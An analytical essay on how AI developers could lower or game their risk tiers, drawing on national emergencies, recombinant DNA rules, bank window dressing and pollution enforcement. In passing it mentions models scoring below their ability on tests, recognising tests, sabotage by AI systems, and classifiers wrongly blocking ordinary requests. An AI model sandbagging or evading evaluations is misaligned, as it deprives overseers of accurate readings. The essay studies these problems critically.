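Just over half of the 47 emergencies had been in force for more than 11 years. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981. Emergencies that rely on the main economic-sanctions law had lasted nearly nine years on average by January 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The list has grown since June. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) added an emergency in August. In September President Trump extended the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which has now been renewed 25 years in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

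The five apparent lapses give little support to expiry defaults, because they mostly removed measures that the president no longer needed or wanted. One was an emergency concerning Iran whose restrictions a president had already revoked, and another protected Russian assets that a newer emergency already covered. A third concerned the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The last two, over the power grid and critical minerals, dated from 2020 and lapsed after a change of president.

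Expiry dates didn't prevent oscillation either. Presidents have declared, ended and redeclared an emergency over the southern border, and have imposed, lifted and reimposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The grid emergency of August 2026 covers the same subject as an earlier one that had lapsed. Each reversal followed a change of government, so a deadband or waiting period would not have prevented it.

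Renewing an emergency takes little effort, and the person who renews it is the one who holds its powers. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, points out that Trump extended an emergency over energy supplies in January 2026 without further explanation. In December the government renewed one over drug trafficking although overdose deaths had fallen by 14%, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026). That renewal may have been justified, since many people were still dying, but the Act sets no level at which the emergency must end.

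The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such resolutions subject to the president's veto. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counts one emergency that Congress has effectively ended. The Act also requires Congress to vote every six months on whether each emergency should continue, which it has basically never done, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025).

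These figures somewhat overstate lock-in. Many emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions against governments whose conduct hasn't changed much, such as North Korea's. An emergency declaration can also outlast the measures taken under it. In 2014 President Obama ended the main protections for Iraqi assets under one emergency but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

Even so, the emergencies are better evidence than the government's terrorism bulletins, which also had expiry dates, because sanctions impose costs on people who want them to end. The emergencies suggest that an expiry date mostly gives whoever controls renewal the result they already wanted. A president who finds the powers useful keeps them, while an AI developer that finds its safeguards expensive would let them lapse. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress hasn't passed, would end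 each emergency after 30 days unless Congress extended it, which would move the decision to people who don't hold the powers.

### How biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA

The American rules for recombinant DNA research are a rare case of strict tiers being relaxed in stages. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, usually inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. Scientists postponed certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks. They agreed that protection should be strictest at the start and change as methods improved and the risks became clearer.

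The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued its first guidelines in June 1976. They combined four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, with "biological containment", the use of bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Putting random pieces of human DNA into bacteria required one of the two strictest laboratory levels and specially weakened bacteria.

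*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records the main revisions. The evidence in the last column comes partly from other accounts of the period.

| Date | Change | Evidence or review behind it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, and a written procedure for future changes | Expert workshops, public meetings |
| January and November 1980 | Lower containment for most work with *E. coli* K-12, then for other hosts, and less reporting to NIH | Tests on mice, advice from specialists on viruses |
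| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt | Request from local safety committees |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding | Year-long review |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that adding pieces of DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. It survives poorly in the human gut, and researchers had tried and failed to make it cause disease by giving it genes from disease-causing strains. Virologists met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 and judged that working with viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less dangerous.

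Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH then ran the best-known experiment, putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12. They reported in 1979 that mice fed or injected with the bacteria did not catch the virus when the bacteria carried a single copy of its DNA. The experiment tested the feared accident directly, though with only one virus.

According to Johnson's chronology, NIH proposed its programme for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after the first general relaxation. That first step therefore relied mostly on expert judgement and existing studies, which is a reason not to treat the case as a model of evidence-based relaxation. The historian Susan Wright has also argued that scientific and commercial interests shaped the consensus, and the scientists giving advice often belonged to the profession that wanted looser rules.

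The procedure limited their influence somewhat. Proposed changes had to be published at least 30 days before NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met. The committee discussed them in public, and the NIH director made the final decision. In December 1978 NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom weren't biologists.

In 1981 two committee members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for an alternative by Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the group. Her alternative kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The committee could relax the rules for K-12 because it did not have to relax them for everything else.

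The 1981 exemption does not fit the ratchet thesis well. It followed a letter from representatives of the local committees that reviewed experiments, and one might expect these people to defend their role. But the committees belonged to the universities and institutes that paid for the reviews, so they may have felt the costs more than officials usually do.

The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt, except with DNA from the more dangerous groups of microbes. Laboratories worldwide have done the exempt work for more than four decades, and there seems to be no recorded outbreak from it. If N laboratory-years pass without an accident, the yearly risk per laboratory is probably below 3/N (the 95% upper limit), so 30,000 uneventful laboratory-years would put it below 1 in 10,000. Such a record is good evidence against frequent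 small accidents but much weaker evidence against a rare catastrophe, so it made sense to keep the dangerous microbes out of the exemption.

AI developers would find this hard to copy model by model. K-12 stayed the same organism, so evidence about it accumulated over the years, but developers replace their models within months. The kinds of requests people send change more slowly, so a developer could test whether answering a particular category of biology questions helps anyone do harm. If it doesn't, the developer could exempt that category while keeping the model's tier and other safeguards.

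### What needless safeguards cost

The two published measurements of wrongly blocked requests that seem most relevant concern Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), reported that a version of the system blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, reported that 0.05% of requests were wrongly blocked, using much less compute.

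The average rate of wrongly blocked requests across all users doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose one request in 200 concerns biology that resembles weapons work, and every wrongly blocked request falls in that group. If the overall rate is 0.05%, the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of the group's requests. This is a serious obstacle for a virologist, but most customers never notice it, so customers as a whole may put little pressure on the company to fix it.

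The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also shows that a company can reduce the burden of a tier without moving its models to a lower one. Better classifiers helped every model that used them, and nobody had to prove that any model was harmless. Cyber safeguards may be harder to refine, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many harmless requests its safeguards for Astra block.

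### Does lock-in matter if models keep improving?

Arguably, a company hardly needs a way to lower a model's tier, because its next model will probably belong in the higher tier anyway. Suppose a good study finds only a 1% chance that a company's best model is dangerous. With the illustrative losses used earlier, the lower tier is the better choice when that chance is below 4.8%. If each new release triples the odds of danger, the next model has a 2.9% chance of being dangerous and the one after that 8.3%. The company would lower its safeguards and restore them two releases later. At the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra models, the safeguards would stay lowered for about five months, which might be too short to justify the change.

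This is a good argument about a company's most capable model, but most companies also sell smaller and older ones. GPT-6 Luna, for example, has the same High ratings as the more capable GPT-6 Sol, and improvements in Astra don't make Luna more dangerous. Customers use small models because they are cheap, and may keep using one long after its maker has turned to newer models.

Restrictions on whole categories of use can last even longer. When a company reuses its classifiers on a new model, it also reuses the list of topics they block. Each new model is a reason to keep the list, and nobody may ever check whether a particular topic needed to be on it. The recombinant DNA committee avoided this by reviewing types of experiment separately. As capabilities rise, lowering a leading model's tier becomes less important, but small models and individual topics still need review.

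### When open models catch up

Once a model with comparable abilities is free to download, a determined attacker can use that one instead. The developer's safeguards then stop fewer attacks but inconvenience honest users as much as before. This marginal-risk case for lowering safeguards is strongest for open-weight models because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

By recent estimates, developers would not have to wait long. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on general benchmarks (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). If the cyber gap holds, people will be able to download a model with hacking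 abilities like Astra's by about April 2027, seven months after OpenAI released Astra under its Critical safeguards.

The difference between the two estimates shows why a developer can't rely on a general benchmark. A downloadable model might match a closed one at mathematics while remaining months behind at hacking. Even if their test scores match, a novice may lack the expensive hardware and skill needed to run a large downloadable model. If safeguards on the closed model turn away 100 would-be attackers and 60 of them switch to a downloadable one, the safeguards still stop the other 40.

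If defenders get an ability six months before most attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws. That supports strict safeguards for the first six months and perhaps looser ones later, but only if defenders make the repairs. This works less well in biology, because a society can't protect its citizens against a new disease as quickly as a company can patch its software.

The more serious objection is that each developer can cite the others' releases. OpenAI used a marginal-risk comparison when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They found that it might slightly exceed existing open models in biology but did not substantially advance what open models could do, and this contributed to the decision to release. Once released, the gpt-oss models became part of the baseline for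 the next developer's comparison.

Small increases in risk can add up even if each company compares itself honestly with its rivals. Suppose four companies each stop 95% of misuse attempts, and each considers it negligible to go one percentage point below its weakest rival. If they take turns doing so, one each quarter, the weakest protection falls to 75% after five years, and attackers can choose the company that has it. OpenAI's rival-release clause would not let it go below a rival, but a company without that condition could.

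A baseline that developers can't influence avoids this problem. The virologists at Ascot also assessed marginal risk, but they compared viral DNA inside K-12 with the natural virus, which would not become more dangerous if NIH relaxed its rules. When OpenAI decides whether a model belongs in a tier, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, which are also fixed. That baseline doesn't help OpenAI judge how much good its safeguards still do in 2026, because that depends on which models attackers can get.

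## How can the criteria for coming down be gamed?

A developer that wants a lower tier can make its model safer, or it can look for an easier way to meet the exit criteria. AI companies have hardly any written exit criteria, so the best measurements of this kind of gaming come from banking and pollution control.

### Banks that shrink in December

The largest international banks must fund themselves with extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, because their failure would damage the whole financial system. This surcharge depends on a score for the bank's size, complexity and ties to other institutions. In the main American version, it rises in steps of half a percentage point for every 100 points. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, one step means $5 billion more capital, so a bank just above a threshold has a strong reason to lower its score slightly.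 Regulators have traditionally taken most of the figures from a single day, 31 December.

The American rule is also slower to raise the surcharge than to lower it. If a bank calculates a lower surcharge in 2027 from its figures for the end of 2026, the reduction applies from January 2028, but an increase would apply only from January 2029. The delay gives the bank time to raise capital, but also another December in which to bring its score back down.

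*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow, 2019) used supervisory data on European banks and found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), at the Federal Reserve, found that American banks also lowered their systemic importance scores in the fourth quarter, largely by cutting derivatives contracts.

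*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) examines a different rule, the limit on how much a bank may borrow relative to its capital. Many foreign banks calculated that ratio from quarter-end figures, while American banks had to use averages over the quarter. Using confidential daily data on repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities, Munyan found that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at the end of every quarter. This suggests that the choice between a snapshot and an average matters a great deal.

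Banks can do this because they know the date in advance and can reverse the change cheaply afterwards. If an AI exit rule relied on one scheduled round of tests, developers would also know the date in advance, and perhaps they could reverse their changes just as cheaply.

### Earning the way out of a strict group

American pollution inspectors rarely visited factories and fined them even more rarely, but most factories seemed to comply most of the time. The economist Winston Harrington's 1988 paper, *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, explains this by dividing firms into two groups. Inspectors mostly leave the first group alone, but they move a firm to the second if they catch it violating the rules. They inspect the second group more often and impose fines, and a firm can return to the first group only after an inspection finds it in compliance.

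A firm in the strict group therefore has two reasons to comply. It avoids the fine, and it may earn its way back to a group where it can save money by violating the rules again. Suppose inspectors visit a firm in the relaxed group with probability p₁ and one in the strict group with probability p₂. The fine is F in the strict group and zero in the relaxed one, a clean inspection releases the firm with probability u, and a cost one period later counts for β times as much as a cost now. The firm complies in the strict group as long as compliance costs less per period than

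p₂F × (1 + βp₂u / (1 − β + βp₁)).

The first part, p₂F, is the expected fine. The rest comes from the hope of leaving. With p₁ = 10%, p₂ = 50%, F = 10 and β = 0.95, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of release after a clean inspection | Average stay for a compliant firm | Highest cost of compliance the firm will bear | Share of time it complies, if it will bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
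| 100% | 2 periods | 21 | 17% |
| 20% | 10 periods | 8 | 50% |
| 0% | For ever | 5 | 100% |

Making the exit harder leads some firms to comply more and others to stop complying. A firm whose compliance costs 7 goes from complying a sixth of the time to half the time, because it spends longer in the group where compliance is worth the cost. If compliance costs 15, the firm stops complying because release has become too unlikely to justify the expense. When nobody can leave a tier, firms in it no longer have the second reason to comply, which is the chance of release.

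If the strict group has burdens of its own, such as extra reporting, making it hard to leave gives firms a stronger incentive to comply before they enter it. Lengthening the average stay from two periods to ten, for example, makes the total burden of entering about five times as large.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer examined a real system of this kind in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator". The plant then faces closer scrutiny and higher fines until it resolves its violations. Using records of inspections, violations, fines and investments at plants in heavily polluting industries, the economists estimated that investment, fines and the designation itself were all costly to most plants. They then simulated enforcement that ignored a plant's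 history and found that, with fines held constant, pollution damage would rise by 164%.

That figure comes from a model, not from a place that abolished escalating enforcement, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes plant managers. But it is good evidence that a strict status can change behaviour when it is hard to leave. The exit requirement was also useful, since a plant usually had to fix the problem to meet it.

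The lesson transfers poorly to AI in one respect, because government inspectors could visit a plant without its managers' consent, while AI developers run most of the tests that decide their own tiers. A tier with burdensome requirements gives developers a reason to avoid dangerous abilities, but also a reason not to find them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 partly on the grounds that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

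### Changing the reading

A developer can most easily get a lower reading by putting less effort into the test. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a tester who allows ten will see at least one success 89% of the time. Both results are accurate, but they could put the model in different tiers.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought a large underestimate of the model's abilities was unlikely. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, because it said the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic volunteered all this, and nothing suggests that it was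 trying to get low scores. However, weak testing effort nearly always lowers the score, so an outsider who sees only the score can't tell carelessness from gaming.

Developers can also choose which tests to run. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological abilities, without expert testers or trials with human participants. It reasoned that Claude Mythos Preview was more capable and had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. This is a sensible way to save effort, but Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the measures, including one of evading the screening of DNA orders (0.457 against 0.088). A rule for lowering a tier would need to stop developers from skipping the slow tests whenever results from the quick ones looked reassuring.

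Developers can also game the criteria through how they interpret evidence. Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk from automating research relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the case and found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

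Models may also score below their ability on tests, which is one reason a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Changing the model for the test

The closest equivalent to what banks do in December would be for a developer to alter its model before the test and change it back afterwards. It might train the model to refuse the kind of questions on the test, or submit a version with a particular ability suppressed. There seems to be no public record of a developer doing this to get a lower risk tier.

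Developers have tested one version of a model and released another. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to a public ranking based on users' preferences. The version that people could download ranked much lower. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer seeking a lower risk tier could use the same method to get a low one.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed official tests for years, until researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

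A regulator can detect a swapped model more easily than a bank's temporary change. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's weights, and a tester with access to the company's servers can check that the model in use has the same hash. A matching hash doesn't show whether an ability was only shallowly suppressed, so someone would still need to try to restore it through further training. The check would also have to cover the software around the model, since a developer could leave the weights unchanged and give the model better tools after the test.

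### Changing the threshold

A developer that writes its own policy can also change what the policy requires. AI companies have done this repeatedly. Unlike a weak test, a rewritten policy leaves a public record.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally required the company to defend against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who secretly help a capable government. On 14 May 2025 the company also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The revision changed the safeguards that the tier requires, not the threshold for entering it, but the effect is similar because the standard is easier to meet with fewer attackers to defend against.

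Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons-related help came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the model's safeguards on nearly any request, than through theft. It added that employees had little effect on the overall risk because few of them could steal a model. For models that automate research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

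Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute to meet its own requirements. Anthropic's argument is also incomplete, because having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage. A single thief could put the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article on the news site Obsolete, criticised a different change that month. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it had since replaced that promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The company replied that it had a defined process for such changes and had described this one in a document linked from its website. Obsolete accepted that safety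 plans should change with new information, but wanted a clear distinction between clarifying a commitment and abandoning it.

**Automated research (February and July 2026).** Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the company kept only a much higher one, which requires AI to compress two years of progress into one, and no longer promised the detailed case. Anthropic did not abandon the subject, since it had already begun to publish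 reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models.

In July Anthropic revised the remaining threshold. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools double that pace, restoring it to its former level. Under the new wording, this doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

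Later events make the July change look less like an evasion. In August Anthropic said it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident about this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

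Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, despite the narrower definition. But the declaration had fewer consequences than it would have had under the old policy, as the February rewrite was meant to ensure. A company's willingness to admit that it has crossed a threshold is weaker evidence of candour when the admission has few consequences.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since 26 May 2026, it has covered only models that can replace the rare expertise of world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting such a specialist. Anthropic says the change clarifies what it always meant, and that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold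 would also apply to the new one.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that "clarification" is the wrong word. He argues that a lack of top specialists is only one of many obstacles to making such a weapon, and that a model might help with the others. A well-funded state might also succeed with second-rate virologists.

Mowshowitz is right that this is a revision, but "strictly harder" is a slight overstatement. The new threshold is higher in most respects, but it includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one required a weapon that could do far more. A model that could replace the specialists needed for a COVID-scale weapon would therefore cross the new threshold but not the old one.

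Anthropic's reassurance about earlier models doesn't resolve the concern, because any model below the old threshold is also below a higher one. The change matters if a model could cross the old threshold but not the new one, and the wording suggests that one could. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say so if Opus 4.8 was such a model, though he understood that it was not.

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs. The company rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other categories it rated. In April 2025 it removed the persuasion category, and the next day it released a new model, o3. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk in other ways, including rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

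No OpenAI model had a high rating for persuasion, so the change didn't release any model from the safeguards for that level. The objection is that OpenAI stopped measuring an ability that was still growing. Mowshowitz thinks persuasion belongs in Anthropic's policy too, and points out that a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards was better than Mythos at running an influence campaign.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

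A company can have a good reason for changing the criteria and also benefit from the change, so neither its explanation nor its motive is enough to show whether it is gaming them. The circumstances of the change are better evidence.

| Change | Upcoming decision | Direction | Known effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, April 2025 | Release of o3, a day later | Looser | None rated high |
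| Insiders, May 2025 | Start of ASL-3, eight days later | Looser | Easier standard for Claude Opus 4 |
| Entry-level research, February 2026 | Next model, with the threshold already hard to rule out | Looser | No detailed case required at that level |
| Novel weapons, May 2026 | Release of Opus 4.8 | Mostly looser | None known |
| Pace of research, July 2026 | Risk Report on models as of 15 July | Narrower | None known, and threshold declared met in November |

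The insider change looks most like an evasion. Anthropic made it days before needing it, cited no new evidence about insiders, and made a real requirement easier to meet. The removal of the entry-level research threshold is also troubling, because it came just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below that threshold. The July revision is the easiest to defend as a correction, because it addresses a specific case that the old wording left unclear, and the company later declared that it had met the revised threshold.

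The timing of a change to a definition can mislead on its own, because companies release models so often that almost any change will come shortly before a release, and because people tend to notice a flaw in a rule when they first have to apply it. What the company would have had to do under the old definition is more informative. The company could show this by assessing its next model under both definitions and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the change made a difference for that model and, if so, what the new definition permits.

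If a company's revisions are honest corrections, some of them should make its policy stricter. Anthropic has added thresholds, including one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and its 2026 policy introduced a category for sabotage by AI systems. It also lists its changes openly, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on both of the summer's new definitions. But the stricter rules mostly concerned dangers that were still some way off, while several of the looser ones affected decisions the company would soon have to make.

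Mowshowitz thinks companies should be able to loosen a rule sometimes, because otherwise they would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and he wants companies to accept some real drawbacks from a rule even after they come to think it is mistaken.

### Which remedies would work?

Averaging over time is the natural way to counter banks' cuts to their activity in December. If a bank keeps an activity at 100 for eleven months and cuts it to 80 in the twelfth, the year-end figure is 80 but the monthly average is above 98. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for more of the score. It also proposed replacing the half-point steps in the surcharge with steps of a tenth of a point, so that a bank would gain less by falling just below a threshold.

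Averages are less useful for measuring an AI model's abilities than for measuring things that actually vary, such as the share of attacks a classifier stops each month. A model that fails a dangerous task four times and succeeds once has shown that it can do the task, but its average score hides this. A rule for lowering a tier should therefore give more weight to the best reproducible result than to the mean.

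Fixing the criteria in advance prevents a developer from choosing whichever test gives the most convenient result. Medicine offers some evidence that this matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. A significant benefit from the treatment was reported in 57% of the trials published before 2000, compared with 8% of those published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

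Anthropic tried fixed tests and gave them up in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are real difficulties, but they are a stronger reason to avoid fixed tests for raising a tier than for lowering one, because a new danger may need a new test immediately. A developer that wants to lower a tier has time to name its tests beforehand. If a better test appears in the meantime, the developer can run and report both.

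Outside reviewers can catch errors that a company misses or prefers not to see, as METR did with the staff survey. Their value depends on who chooses them and what they are allowed to say. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to file such false reports, and the factories polluted less.

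Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them and they must have no financial interest in the company. The terms of these reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR's November review had far more access to private data, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

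Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, a review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and either the company or the trust judges that the public version leaves out important information. Since Anthropic's November decision was about its expected progress rather than a particular model, it isn't clear that any model now counts as past the threshold. A company that wanted a lower tier would face a more serious check if an outside review were required before every such decision.

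Unannounced tests would have exposed Volkswagen much sooner. With AI, anyone can buy access to a model and check without warning whether its safeguards still block dangerous requests. But those safeguards also stop outsiders from measuring the model's underlying ability, which determines its tier. An unannounced test of ability needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide, so a regime would have to give testers standing access to one. Even then, surprising the company wouldn't necessarily help if the model can recognise a test from its content.

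A delay before any looser definition takes effect would address the timing problem most directly. Neither Anthropic's policy nor California's law requires advance notice of a change. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic would have had to judge ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 by the old insider standard, Opus 4.8 by the old weapons threshold and its August report by the old wording on research. It could still have made all three changes, but they would have taken effect too late to affect those decisions.

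Such a delay does little harm when a change is a real correction and nothing urgent depends on it. It does more harm if the old rule is badly wrong, because the company must then postpone a release or pay for safeguards it considers pointless. Stricter definitions shouldn't have to wait, so someone would have to decide which changes count as looser. This won't always be obvious. The May 2026 revision, for example, lowered the amount of damage required but raised almost every other requirement. The safest approach to a mixed change would be to apply both definitions during the delay and treat a model as over the threshold if it meets either.

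## What would a workable rule for AI tiers look like?

The remedies against gaming protect an exit rule but don't supply one. The rule has to work when test results are rare and often wrong, and when the company running the tests would prefer a lower tier.

### Four rules on the same readings

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company estimates the risk from one of its models every quarter, on a scale where 50 is the threshold for the higher tier. Its ten readings are 44, 52, 48, 51, 47, 46, 43, 41, 39 and 38. The true risk is above 50 only in quarters 2 to 4, after which defenders fix the software flaws the model could exploit.

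Consider four rules that all raise the tier immediately on a reading of 50 or more but differ in how they lower it:

- Rule A lowers the tier as soon as a reading is below 50.
- Rule B lowers it after two readings in a row at or below 45.
- Rule C lets it lapse two quarters after the last reading of 50 or more.
- Rule D never lowers it.

As in earlier examples, an under-protected quarter costs 20 and an over-protected one costs 1.

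| Rule | Changes of tier | Under-protected quarters | Over-protected quarters | Cost | Cost if the fourth reading is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: single threshold | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| B: two low readings | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: expiry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| D: never lowers | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rule A does badly because it lowers the tier after the reading of 48, while the true risk is still above 50. Rule C is the cheapest if the company completes every test. But if the company misses the fourth test, Rule C counts two quarters from the reading of 52 and lets the tier lapse in quarter 4, when the model is still dangerous. Under an expiry rule, a missing test has the same effect as a low result. Rule B lowers the tier only after low readings, so a missing test can only delay the change.

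The example can't prove that Rule B is best, because another rule would do better on a different series. The result also depends on the penalties. If the penalty for an under-protected quarter were only 2, Rule A would beat Rule B despite changing the tier four times. If each tier change also carried a penalty of 5, Rules C and D would tie at 11, although Rule D would get worse with every further quarter.

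The example also assumes that the readings fall because the risk does. Suppose instead that the model stays dangerous from quarter 2 onwards and its scores drop only because the testers put less effort into each round. Rule A would then cost 140, Rule C 100, Rule B 60 and Rule D nothing. No rule based only on the readings can distinguish these two situations.

### Few readings, with shared errors

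A plant that takes a reading every second can wait for three in a row and lose almost nothing. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so three in a row would span six months to a year. Using the losses given above, each quarter of delay adds a loss of 20 when a dangerous model's tier needs raising and 1 when a safe model's tier could be lowered. A company can therefore wait for several readings before lowering a tier, but not before raising one.

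Repeating a test also helps less than the alarm formulas imply. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, three tests in a row will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if two-thirds of the misses come from a flaw that spoils every repeat, such as a task the model recognises, all three tests will miss the ability about 20% of the time. Further repeats will hardly reduce that figure, so a different kind of test is more useful than another repeat.

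Many tests also stop too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models many more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than benchmarks usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They rose by only about 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks. In a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

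Not every attacker could get the full benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 15 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 8 when they didn't. A bias of this size could still make a deadband ineffective. If the invented readings were all 12 points too low, a reading of 45 would mean a true value of 57, and Rule B would lower the tier of a model that was well above the threshold.

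Test scores can also overstate a model's capabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, so a model may do better on the test than in the real world. This is a good reason to let a company argue that a high score is misleading, but the company should keep the stronger safeguards while it makes the argument.

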